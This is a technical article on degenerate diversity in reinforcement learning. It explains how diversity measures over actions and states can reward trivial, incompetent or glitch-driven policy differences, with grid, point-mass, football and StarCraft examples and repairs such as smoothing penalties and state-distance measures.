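# Degenerate diversity in reinforcement learning policy search

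## Policies, diversity objectives and what makes a difference degenerate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Most reinforcement learning algorithms produce a single way of behaving. Some methods instead train several for the same task and push them to differ, so that users can choose among them. The resulting sets often score well on measures of difference without offering a useful choice, a failure called degenerate diversity. Two of the behaviours may look the same to any observer, another may no longer do the task, and another may work only because of an error in the simulated physics.

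### One task with many solutions

A grid of five by five cells, which Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, use as an example, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The agent starts in the top left cell and has to reach the bottom right one. Its state is the cell it stands in, and its action is a move to a neighbouring cell. A policy, written π, gives the action for each state, or a probability for each action. Suppose that the agent earns 1 on arrival and loses 0.05 with every move. The return J(π) is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, on average:

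$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, each of the 70 routes made up of four moves right and four moves down earns 0.6, and no other route earns more. Fu and colleagues draw five of these routes. Two zigzag along the diagonal and look nearly the same, while a third follows the boundary and looks like a different strategy.

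These routes differ in their occupancy, the distribution of states that a policy visits. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) uses a version over pairs of state and action, d(s,a), which measures how often a policy is in state s and takes action a. The average reward per step is then Σ r(s,a) d(s,a), the sum of these frequencies weighted by reward. This sum reduces a whole distribution to one number, so policies with very different occupancies can earn the same average reward, as the 70 routes do.

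Which of the equally good policies training produces depends on the network's starting weights and on chance during exploration. Repeating the training with other random seeds may therefore find others, but not reliably. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a forward twenty times, each with a different seed, to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game EA SPORTS NHL 26. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand shot from the right. Restarts worked better for Fu and colleagues in a simulated football attack of three players against one defender and a goalkeeper, where four plain runs gave 2.7 distinct passing routes on average, against 3.0 for their own diversity method. In a counter-attack with full teams, the average for restarts fell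 to 1.7, while the two versions of the method reached 3.0 and 3.3.

### Why people want several policies

Robustness is a common motive for seeking diverse policies. Zahavy and colleagues expect a set of good but different policies to cope better with changes in the environment and to provide behaviours for later tasks. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, want to give a person several policies to choose from. If several small doses of a drug work about as well as one large dose, a clinician may want to see both options, because some patients forget to take small doses. Masood and Doshi-Velez used intensive-care records to learn four policies that differed in the treatments they gave. The policies had an estimated value of about 9.33, against 9.29 for the clinicians' own practice, but these estimates come from old records and no patients were treated under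 the new policies.

Cooperation is another reason to seek diversity, because an agent that has only played with its own training partner may fail with a stranger. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021) therefore use diversity within a population of policies to improve cross-play, the score with partners from other training runs.

A set of policies can also serve as a list of what the reward leaves undetermined. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) write in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* that one reason to keep different strategies is to make the available alternatives explicit. The search for alternative hypotheses, meaning goals other than the intended one that fit the training reward equally well, uses sets of policies in the same way. This use is also the most exposed to degenerate diversity,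 because near-copies lengthen the list without adding alternatives.

### Three objectives

All the methods need a diversity measure D, which measures how much two policies, or the members of a set of policies, differ. The methods vary in how they combine D with the return.

The simplest combination is a weighted bonus:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)+\lambda\, D(\pi,\ \text{policies found so far})$$

Masood and Doshi-Velez use this form, with D as the distance to the most similar earlier policy and the weight λ set to 1 in all their experiments. In *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020) add λ times the population's diversity to the sum of its members' returns. They measure diversity as the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, which is zero if any two members behave identically. Under either objective, a policy may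 give up return whenever the weighted gain in diversity is larger than the loss. One approach reviewed in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead multiplies an action's reward by the sum of its distances to the other sampled actions, so an action with zero reward earns nothing, however unusual it is.

Fu and colleagues turn diversity into a condition. They ask for the highest total return subject to a minimum distance δ between every two policies:

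$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M}\; \sum_i J(\pi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi_j,\pi_k)\ge\delta\ \text{ for all } j\ne k$$

Fu and colleagues set δ by training two policies without any constraint, measuring the distance between them, and multiplying it by 1.2 or 1.4. The objective sets no minimum return, so if the only policies left that satisfy the distance constraint are bad, the method still accepts the best of them.

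The reverse arrangement makes diversity the thing to maximise and puts the condition on the return:

$$\max_{\Pi}\; \text{Diversity}(\Pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)\ge\alpha v^*\ \text{ for every }\pi\text{ in }\Pi$$

Here v\* is the return of the best policy and α lies between 0 and 1, so with α = 0.9 each member must earn at least 90% of the best return. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) adopts this near-optimality constraint from DOMiNO, the method of Zahavy and colleagues. The constraint excludes poor policies, but among those that satisfy it, training maximizes the diversity score. Under Fu and colleagues' condition, by contrast, the pressure to differ ends once the distance reaches δ. Flaws in the diversity measure can therefore affect the policies more under the near-optimality constraint.

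### Training together or in turn

A set of policies can be trained jointly or sequentially. Joint training of M policies must satisfy M(M−1)/2 pairwise conditions, and each policy must keep its distance from others that are still changing. In sequential training, the earlier policies stay fixed, and only i−1 conditions apply to the i-th policy.

The sequential method is greedy, so an early choice can block good later ones. But Fu and colleagues prove that if D is a true distance, sequential training with the threshold halved to δ/2 reaches at least the total return of the best joint solution at δ. The members of the joint solution lie at least δ apart, so a policy already chosen by the sequential method can be closer than δ/2 to at most one of them. Otherwise, two members would be closer than δ to each other. The first i−1 choices can therefore rule out at most i−1 of the i members with the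 highest returns. At least one of these is still available for the i-th choice, so that choice has at least the return of the i-th best member. The proof assumes that every stage finds its true optimum, which real training does not guarantee.

In practice, the fact that sequential training poses an easier problem seems to matter more than its greediness. Fu and colleagues tested both approaches in a small two-dimensional world where touching any landmark gave a reward of 1, training as many policies as there were landmarks. With four landmarks, joint training discovered 2.0 of them on average and sequential training 3.5. With five, joint training discovered 2.2 and sequential training 4.5. Fuchs and colleagues also train policies in turn, because a fixed target makes training more stable and the tool easier for game testers to use. This is slow, though, as ten rounds took 14 hours and thirty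 took 48. Hedayatian and colleagues still train jointly. Neither approach helps if the alternatives are too hard to find. Braun and colleagues point out that in robot manipulation a set of policies may collapse to one behaviour because training too rarely comes across another one to reinforce.

### Three families of measure

Measures over actions compare what two policies would do in the same state. With q as some distribution of states,

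$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[\tilde D\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where D̃ is any distance between two sets of action probabilities. Lupu and colleagues use a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence between policies for this purpose.

Measures over occupancy compare where the policies go. Zahavy and colleagues describe each state and action by features φ, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and average them over the policy's occupancy to get a vector ψ. They then take the squared distance between two policies' vectors, ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖². Hedayatian and colleagues use similar behaviour descriptors, which are expected sums of signals that the user picks.

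The remaining family uses a discriminator, a classifier that learns to predict which policy produced a state. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) train one network that takes a code z as an extra input and learns a different behaviour, called a skill, for each code. The classifier q(z | s) predicts the code from the state, and the skills receive more reward when the prediction is correct, which raises the mutual information between code and state. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) analysed skill discrimination in terms of average features and concluded that its result depends on the algorithm's initialization and that it cannot guarantee diversity.

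### Degenerate diversity

Degenerate diversity is a high diversity score from policies that differ trivially, are incompetent, or differ only because of a fault in the environment.

Trivial differences are easy to produce in the grid. Swapping one move right with the move down next to it in a zigzag route creates a new route that passes through one different cell and earns the same 0.6. Every zigzag has seven such neighbours. Trivial differences are even easier to produce in football. Fu and colleagues describe an idle player far from the attack whose arbitrary actions can raise an action-based diversity score without affecting the team's play.

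An incompetent policy is different because it has stopped doing the task. An agent that walks to the top right corner and stays there has an occupancy unlike that of any successful route. Masood and Doshi-Velez found this pattern in two older methods, whose trajectories hardly overlapped but whose returns were poor, and they insist that diversity means something only above a threshold of quality. An objective can even pay for incompetence. The one from which Hedayatian and colleagues start adds up the returns fᵢ and subtracts a penalty for every two policies that behave alike, and the penalty grows with the returns of both. A policy can therefore shrink its penalty by doing worse. The effective weight on the return of policy k is

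$$W_k=1-\tfrac12\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{f_i/f_k}\;\exp\!\big(-\lVert b_k-b_i\rVert^2/\ell^2\big)$$

where b is the behaviour descriptor and ℓ sets how far the penalty reaches. With three equally good policies at the same spot as policy k, the weight is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, and training pushes the return of policy k down. Hedayatian and colleagues report that such reversals led to "degenerate behaviors" from which policies did not easily recover. Their method holds the weight at 1.

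Faults in the environment are harder to screen out, because they can raise the return as well as the diversity score. Suppose a programming error lets the agent step off the left edge of the grid and reappear on the right. It needs five moves instead of eight and earns 0.75. No floor on the return removes this policy. With α = 0.9, the floor rises to 0.675, and all 70 legitimate routes fall below it.

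These failures have no settled name. Fu and colleagues use "fake diversity" for cases where a score based on visited states does not match what they see in the replays, and "misleading diversity" for cases where adding actions to the measure spoils the result. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how best to formulate the search for distinct solutions.

The failures share a cause. An optimiser changes a policy in whatever way most readily raises the objective, which includes D. A swapped move in the grid or a twitch of an idle player raises D without lowering return. Learning a new gait lowers return a great deal, since a humanoid that turns a walk into a hop will usually fall many times on the way. In *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) contrast a difference at a single time step with learning different walking styles, and consider the problem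 worse with several agents, because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of agents. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more randomness varies behaviour but doesn't guarantee meaningful diversity, and often doesn't improve the policy.

Whether a difference between policies is trivial depends on what the set is for, so no formula can determine it. If one cell of the grid holds wet paint, two zigzags that differ only in that cell are meaningfully different, because only one of them avoids the paint. Fuchs and colleagues look for the kind of exploits that would ruin a robotics experiment, because the game's developers want to find weaknesses in the goalkeeper before the players do. Following the developers' advice, they treat two scoring strategies as the same if they use the same shot type from positions within two metres of each other.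 A backhand and a snapshot from nearly the same place therefore count as different strategies. On their first run, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

Other papers bring in the purpose at different stages. *DGPO* (2022) relies on expert knowledge to choose the evaluation metric, which in the video game Pong tracks only the position of one paddle. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses human judgement during training. A human overseer labels kinds of behaviour, and the method rewards skills both for being distinguishable and for probably belonging to a kind the overseer considers relevant.

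## Actions that differ without changing the outcome

Diversity measures based on actions leave out what happens after the action, and environments often respond to very different actions in almost the same way. For example, rapid pushes on a heavy body average out, and two different commands may have the same effect. A policy can therefore raise its diversity score with little or no loss of return. Researchers still use such measures. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026), for instance, uses the Jensen–Shannon bonus of Lupu and colleagues to train its populations.

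### Pushes that cancel out

A 1 kg mass starts at rest on a frictionless track. A policy sets the force on it 50 times a second, so each force acts for 0.02 s. The state includes the step number, so the policy can base the force on the time. One policy alternates between +1 N and −1 N, starting with +1 N. The mass speeds up to 0.02 m/s in the first step and slows to a standstill in the second, moving 0.4 mm to the right over the two steps. After 25 such pairs, or one second, it is 1 cm from where it started. A second policy alternates starting with −1 N and ends 1 cm to the left, so the two end 2 cm apart. Two other policies push steadily for one second, one with +1 N and the other with −1 N. Each moves the mass by ½ · 1 · 1² = 0.5 m, and they end 1 m apart.

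In both comparisons the forces differ by 2 N at every step. A measure that averages the distance between actions therefore gives the two pairs the same score, although the gap in position is fifty times larger for one pair than for the other. The alternating policies show action jitter, meaning rapid changes in the action that largely cancel out. If the policies instead repeat the sequence +1, −1, −1, +1, the mass returns to its starting point at zero speed every four steps, and two policies that do this in opposite phase keep their masses within 0.8 mm of each other.

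A faster controller makes this worse. With 500 decisions a second, the policies that alternate at every step end only 2 mm apart, the steady ones still end 1 m apart, and a bonus that adds up over the steps pays out ten times as often. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves a general version of the point. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under a policy, and Q(s,a) the expected return if the agent first takes action a once and then follows the policy. With a time step of δt,

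$$Q(s,a)=V(s)+O(\delta t)$$

so the effect of a single action shrinks at least in proportion to the time step. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) reaches the same result and gives the intuitive reason, which is that the action applies only for that short window. One odd action therefore costs little return at a high control rate, while an action-based bonus for it can be as large as ever. Odd actions matter to the outcome when they add up, as the steady pushes do, and jitter keeps them from adding up.

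Policies trained with neural networks jitter even without diversity pressure. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) describes high-frequency oscillation as characteristic of deep reinforcement learning. The usual smoothness score comes from *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). The score measures how much fast variation the actions contain, so a lower score means smoother actions.

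In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this score on five simulated control tasks, with ten training runs for each of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. They switched off random sampling of actions before measuring, so the scores reflect only what the network computes. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their smoothing method reduced the PPO score from 1.464 under ordinary training to 0.127, while return rose from 1411 to 2973. With SAC, the score fell from 2.286 to 0.557 and return rose from 3656 to 4251. Over all ten combinations of task and algorithm, the score fell by 63.2% on average, and mean return did not fall in any of them. They had tuned the strength of the smoothing to preserve return, so this was expected, but the result still shows that policies with far less jitter can perform at least as well.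 The task reward leaves much of the fast variation in the actions undetermined, so a policy can increase a diversity bonus over actions through that variation.

Sensor noise adds to the jitter in a policy's actions. When Ahn and colleagues disturbed each sensor reading of Hopper, a one-legged robot, by up to a tenth of its usual spread, the SAC policy's jitter score rose from 1.507 to 2.199, but its return barely changed.

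Jitter does matter on real hardware, where it wears out parts and uses energy. Mysore and colleagues cut a quadrotor drone's power consumption by almost 80% with smoother control. Two policies that trace the same path in simulation may therefore differ a good deal in how long they can fly. That difference matters when choosing a policy for a drone, but it is a poor reason to count the two policies as separate strategies.

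### Duplicate actions and idle players

In the extreme case, different actions lead to exactly the same state. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) gives an example with three actions, two of which lead to one state and the third to another. Suppose one policy always takes the first of the two duplicates and another always takes the second. Both policies reach the same state, but because they never take the same action, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their action distributions is at its maximum of log 2.

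Baram and colleagues study a related problem in single policies. Many algorithms reward entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, because random choices help the agent explore. If two of three actions lead to one state and the third leads to another, choosing all three with equal probability maximizes entropy but takes the agent to the first state two times out of three. To visit both states equally often, the agent would have to choose the third action half the time.

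The simulated football game used by Fu and colleagues has duplicate actions as well as players without influence, such as the idle player far from the attack. How much such a player can add to the score depends on the measure. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, use the cross-entropy

$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

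where τ is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The value is high when the new policy πᵢ takes actions that the earlier policy πⱼ would rarely take. If the players on a team choose independently, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per player, and each term counts equally. Suppose that the earlier policy keeps a distant defender still with probability 0.97 and gives each of three other actions a probability of 0.01. A new policy that makes him take one of the three raises his term from 0.03 to 4.6 at every step. An equally unusual decision by the player with the ball would earn no more.

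Fu and colleagues tested what happens when training can exploit this. In one test, they replaced the distance between states in their sequential method with the cross-entropy over actions. In another, they took a version that compares states with a kernel, a similarity measure that decreases with distance, and added all players' actions to the states. The table gives the number of distinct strategies among four policies, averaged over three runs.

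| Diversity measure | Three against one | Counter-attack | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (restarts with new seeds) | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy over actions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Learned distance between states | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Kernel over states | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Kernel over states and actions | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy bonus overexploits duplicate actions and produces nearly identical behaviour, especially in the two scenarios with eleven players. On the corner task, the bonus averaged 1.7 strategies over three runs, against 2.0 for restarts. That is a difference of one strategy in total, so it is not evidence that the bonus did harm. The gap between the bonus and the state distance is larger, at four strategies over three runs.

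The kernel result is more striking because the measure still included the states. The kernel gives two states s and s′ a similarity of exp(−‖s − s′‖²/2σ²). A standard way to add a player's action is as a list of zeros with a single 1 for the chosen action, which puts two different actions at a squared distance of 2. If Fu and colleagues kept σ² = 0.02, their setting for football, changing one player's action multiplies the similarity by e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 · 10⁻²². The players' positions on the pitch then hardly affect whether two policies count as different. A policy can meet the distance requirement just by having an idle player take an action that the earlier policy never used.

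The same arithmetic applies with three attackers, yet the count stayed at 3.0. Restarts already found 2.7 strategies in that case, so even a useless measure could do little to lower the count. Fu and colleagues themselves attribute the difference to the number of agents.

Action-based scores can also mislead people who use them to judge a finished set. Zhou and colleagues applied the determinant score of Parker-Holder and colleagues to sets of policies for the strategy game StarCraft II, on a map with two large units facing 64 small ones. Policies from restarts looked identical to a human observer but scored 0.981 out of 1. Sets with two, three and four visibly different strategies all scored 1.000, so the score did not distinguish between them. Zhou and colleagues suggest a possible reason: units can attack and then move, or move and then attack, which looks the same to a viewer but gives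 different action probabilities at every step. Their main comparison lists two strategies for restarts on this map, so the identical-looking policies may come from a separate set of runs.

### Where comparing actions works

Action measures do better where every agent takes part and each action has a visible effect. On a small StarCraft map, two marines both attack one enemy that can only fight at close range. Zhou and colleagues trained four policies there with their cross-entropy method, RSPO, and obtained four distinct ways to win, while restarts gave two. Fu and colleagues later compared methods by how widely a set of policies spreads over the game's states. RSPO scored 0.032 on this map, equal to the best of the other older methods and not far below the two methods based on state distance, which scored 0.036 and 0.038.

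The measure does not fully explain RSPO's results, however. Lupu and colleagues' divergence also compares actions, but Zhou and colleagues found only one strategy with it on the small map. RSPO trains policies one after another and ignores the task reward on any trajectory too similar to an earlier policy's. When Zhou and colleagues used the same cross-entropy to train policies jointly, they found three strategies.

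Comparing actions can work better than comparing states when states vary for reasons unrelated to the policy. Zhou and colleagues put an agent in the middle of a field with four landmarks and rewarded it for reaching any of them. When the landmarks were fixed, the method of Masood and Doshi-Velez, which compares distributions of states, found all four destinations in four of five runs. When the landmarks were placed at random, it did no better than restarts, while RSPO still found all four. Random placement changes the visited states whatever the agent's goal, but the direction of the agent's moves in any given layout reveals that goal. RSPO differs from the older method in more than its measure, so Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant that changed only the measure. They concluded from this comparison that state measures may work less well when states vary a lot.

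Evidence from humanoid locomotion is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues expect action measures to cause fewer problems there because the action space is small and actions correlate closely with states. RSPO achieved a diversity score of 0.53, which tied with one of their two methods and beat every other earlier method. But this score measures the distance between joint torques, the forces that the actions control, so jitter could raise it too. RSPO's average return was also only 1455, compared with 5299 for ordinary training.

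### Repairs and their cost

Smoothness penalties are the best-tested repair for jitter. The simplest one adds the squared change in the policy's output μ from one state to the next to the training loss:

$$L_T=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mu(s_t)-\mu(s_{t+1})\rVert^2\big]$$

The policies that alternate between +1 N and −1 N incur a penalty of 2² = 4 for every reversal, and the steady ones incur none. An optimiser can reduce the penalty by reversing the force less often, but then the mass has time to move. Two policies that reverse the force every five steps, in opposite phase, make 9 reversals in a second instead of 49 and end 10 cm apart instead of 2 cm. The penalty therefore favours differences that have some effect, but it does not prevent two smooth policies from differing in useless ways. The smoothness experiments train single policies, so the benefit for a diverse set is an inference from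 this arithmetic.

Other versions penalise higher-order changes. Kwak and Hwang penalise changes in the rate at which actions change. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalise jerk, which is one order higher. Across four control tasks, they found that jerk penalties produced the smoothest actions, with competitive performance. In heating and ventilation control, smooth policies switched equipment 60% less often.

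Strong smoothing can stop a policy from reacting when it needs to. With SAC on Ant, Ahn and colleagues found that a strong penalty throughout training reduced the return from 3656 to 2572. When they raised the penalty gradually from zero to the same final strength, the return was 4251, though the actions were less smooth (a score of 0.557 instead of 0.290). They explain that the policy can first learn what earns reward and then smooth it. On Hopper and a two-legged walker, strong smoothing preserved much more return when it penalised changes in action along the path the agent actually takes than when it penalised changes in action under any small change in the state. The smoothing methods they timed added between 19.8% and 83.5% to training time. Subtracting the penalty from the reward instead is common and simple, but Ahn and colleagues cite earlier reports that this can increase oscillation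 when rewards are sparse.

A filter can remove jitter without retraining. A filter whose output is 90% of its previous output plus 10% of the new action reduces an alternating force of ±1 N to about ±0.05 N. The difference between the two alternating policies shrinks from 2 N to about 0.1 N, while the steady policies soon differ by almost 2 N again. If the filtered force drives the mass, however, every intended change in force is delayed. After a switch from 0 to 1 N, the output takes 22 steps, or 0.44 s, to reach 90% of the new value. Filtering only inside the diversity measure avoids this delay, but then a brief action that matters, such as a well-timed shot, has little effect on the measure.

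The policy can also choose a short stretch of smooth motion instead of a force at every instant. This limits jitter by design, but the agent can only make a new decision between stretches. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) compared controllers that made decisions every 32 ms with versions that made them every 128 ms. The paper's own controller largely kept its performance at the slower rate, while the others lost more. In the point-mass example, a disturbance of 1 N just after a decision moves the mass by 0.5 mm within 32 ms and by 8 mm within 128 ms. An 8 mm displacement may be harmless for a slow reaching movement but too much for catching or balancing.

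Less frequent decisions help learning, because with fewer of them per episode it is easier to work out which one earned the reward. Imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations, provides indirect evidence. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) trained three such methods on demonstrations at 60 and at 15 actions a second, and found that they generally performed worse at the higher rate.

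Smoothing does nothing about duplicates, since a policy can hold one duplicate action steadily while another policy holds the other. Baram and colleagues instead treat actions with the same result as one. In a deterministic environment they replace the usual entropy term −log π(a|s) with

$$-\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)+\eta(s,a)\big)$$

where η(s,a) is the total probability of all other actions that lead to the same next state. Choosing among duplicates then earns nothing extra. To find the duplicates, they train a model that guesses the action from the states before and after it, which is usually easier than predicting the next state. They report improvements in a grid world with several copies of the action "right" and on standard game and robotics benchmarks. A diversity measure between policies could merge actions in the same way. But exact merging misses jitter, because +1 N and −1 N do lead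 to slightly different states, and it misses an idle player who wanders about.

Idle agents are the hardest case because their actions can be smooth and distinct but still irrelevant to the outcome. Fu and colleagues note that changing the task reward could discourage idle actions, but this takes engineering for each game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains that statistical measures of diversity cannot recognise a variation as irrelevant because they do not use the task reward.

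Zhou and colleagues warn that their action bonus may focus on "visually indistinguishable action changes", and in harder tasks they add a second bonus for rewards that a model trained on an earlier policy predicts badly. They tested the combination in a grid game where two agents can eat apples for a small reward or catch a monster together for a larger one. An agent that meets the monster alone receives a penalty. Over 20 rounds, the action bonus alone produced agents that ate apples or waited together for the monster at an edge or in a corner. With both bonuses, training also found the best strategy, in which the agents stay together and chase the monster.

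## Differences in states that do not matter

Two policies can also differ in their states in ways that do not matter. Their actions may differ only in states that neither policy reaches. They may pass through different states that are a negligible distance apart. Or their states may differ in a feature unrelated to behaviour, such as whether a lamp in the room is on. Each case needs its own fix, and a measure that handles one can still fail on the others.

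### States that neither policy visits

In the five by five grid, a policy gives an action for all 24 cells other than the goal, but the agent acts in only eight of them on its way there. One policy follows the top edge and then the right edge, and a second copies it but swaps "right" and "down" in the 16 cells off this route. The agent takes the same route under both policies, yet a score that averages over all 24 cells puts their difference at 67%, because their actions differ in 16 cells. A third policy follows the left edge and then the bottom edge. It must differ from the first policy at the start, but it can match it in every other cell because the two routes share only the start and the goal. The two policies then differ in one cell of 24, or 4%, although no two routes in the grid are further apart.

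A definition in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* has the same weakness if one applies it to every state. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe a policy by its behavioural embedding,

$$\phi(\theta)=\{\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\}_{s\in S}$$

which lists the policy's actions in a finite set of states S, with θ standing for the weights of the network. They point out that when S contains all states and the policies are deterministic, two embeddings are equal only if the policies take the same action everywhere. By this rule, the edge-following policy and its copy have different embeddings.

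Under the main theorem of Parker-Holder and colleagues, for a suitable weight on diversity and if enough optimal policies exist, the objective is highest only when the population consists of distinct optimal policies. If S contains all states, two policies can be distinct in this sense and still never behave differently in a run. In the example that accompanies the theorem, the agent moves left, down or right twice, and five of the possible pairs of moves earn the full reward. The example avoids the issue because its notation lists only the two moves that the agent actually makes, so five rewarded policies have a positive diversity score only if they cover all five pairs. An embedding over all four states would also list the actions in the two states that the agent misses, which can be filled in 3 × 3 = 9 ways. Five policies that make the same two moves could then have five different embeddings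 and a positive score.

The algorithms compare policies on states drawn from experience. One version, which tries out random changes to the weights, uses 20 random states from the most recent iteration. The other version uses gradients and takes its states from the batch of stored experience it is already training on. This mostly excludes states that no policy reaches, though the gradient version starts with 25,000 steps of random actions, which can leave some in the store. Fu and colleagues include an action score of this kind in their grid example but weight every state equally, which is harsher on the score than the sampling that Parker-Holder and colleagues use.

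Pooling the states that a whole population visits solves only part of the problem. Suppose two of a population's three policies follow the top and right edges, and the third follows the left and bottom edges. Together they make 24 moves, seven of them from cells that only the third policy visits. The first two can disagree in all seven cells and so differ in 29% of the pooled states, although their routes are identical. One of them can agree with the third policy everywhere except at the start, which accounts for three of the 24 moves, and so differ from it in only 12.5% of the pooled states.

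Parker-Holder and colleagues report that their embedding is not overly sensitive to the choice of states. But their comparison tracked the best agent's return, which does not measure whether the differences between members were real. A difference in states the agent never visits has no effect unless the environment later changes and takes the agent somewhere new.

### Near and distant routes

Averaging only over the states on the two policies' routes avoids most of this problem, but the score still does not match what an observer sees. Fu and colleagues use the grid to compare the two similar zigzags with each other, and one of the zigzags with the route along the boundary.

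| Measure | Two zigzags | Zigzag and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between actions | ∞ | ∞ |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between trajectories | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of visited states with different actions | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Distance between actions over all states | √7 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |
| Distance between positions, step by step | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between visited states | 5.7 | 11.3 |

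Neither the Kullback–Leibler divergence nor the Jensen–Shannon divergence distinguishes the two pairs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever one policy takes an action that the other gives zero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole trajectories is at its maximum for both pairs, because no two routes are identical.

The share of states with different actions wrongly ranks the two zigzags as more different from each other than the zigzag and the boundary route. Each policy makes eight moves, so two routes contain 16. The zigzags disagree on four moves on each route, which gives 8/16. The zigzag and the boundary route disagree only at the start, which counts once for each route and gives 2/16. This figure is low because Fu and colleagues treat the actions in cells that a policy does not visit as the same. Different actions in those cells would have raised the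 score without changing either route. Even a score that covers only visited states can therefore depend on arbitrary choices, because one policy may never enter a state on the other's route.

Measures over occupancy ignore actions, but many of them capture only whether two policies visit the same states. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with two more routes that share only the start and goal cells with the boundary route. One also stays mostly near the upper boundary, and the other does not. To an observer, the second is clearly more different from the boundary route, but a measure of overlap gives both the same score because the overlap is zero for each.

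The problem is worse when states are continuous, because two trajectories then almost never pass through exactly the same state. Over the second, the two 1 kg masses under alternating forces in opposite phase are on average about 1 cm apart, while the two under steady forces are 33 cm apart. If the state includes the time, neither pair shares a state after the start, so a diversity measure based on overlap gives both pairs the maximum score.

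### Measures of state distance

Fu and colleagues therefore build the distance between states into the measure:

$$D(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\omega}\big[g\big(d(s,s')\big)\big]$$

Here d is the distance between two states and g is a function that increases with it. The distribution ω pairs states of πᵢ with states of πⱼ, and must use each state as often as its policy visits it. The formula compares individual states before averaging. A measure that averaged each trajectory first would miss the difference between a robot that sways a metre to either side and one that walks straight, because their average positions are the same.

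The earth mover's distance is the smallest total distance that the states in one set must move to match the other set. Fu and colleagues leave out the start and the goal, so each route has seven cells. Two mirror-image zigzags share three cells on the diagonal. Each of the other four must move one cell diagonally, a distance of √2, so the total is 4√2 ≈ 5.7. The distance between the zigzag and the boundary route is 11.3, twice as much, which agrees with an observer's impression.

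In larger problems, finding the best pairing at every update would take too long, so Fu and colleagues use two approximations. The simpler one pairs the states at random and applies the kernel from the football tests, known as an RBF kernel. In a state s, the new policy receives the extra reward

$$r(s)=-\frac1H\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_j}\Big[\exp\big(-\lVert s-s'\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big)\Big]$$

where H is the length of the episode and πⱼ is an earlier policy. The reward is a penalty for being close to states that the earlier policy visits. At their setting of σ² = 0.02, the penalty from a state 0.1 away is 78% of the maximum. It falls to 11% at a distance of 0.3 and to about 0.01% at 0.6, so moving still further away earns practically nothing.

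The other approximation uses the Wasserstein distance, the general form of the earth mover's distance. A neural network learns a function f that is high in the new policy's states and low in the earlier policy's states, and the reward is

$$r(s)=\frac1H\Big(f(s)-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\pi_j}\big[f(s')\big]\Big)$$

The function f may change by at most 1 when the state changes by a distance of 1. Without this limit, f could jump from a low to a high value between neighbouring states, and a tiny difference could earn as much reward as a large one. Fu and colleagues impose the limit only roughly, by keeping every weight of the network between −0.01 and 0.01. Both versions compare stacks of the four most recent states instead of single states, so they can distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise laps through the same positions.

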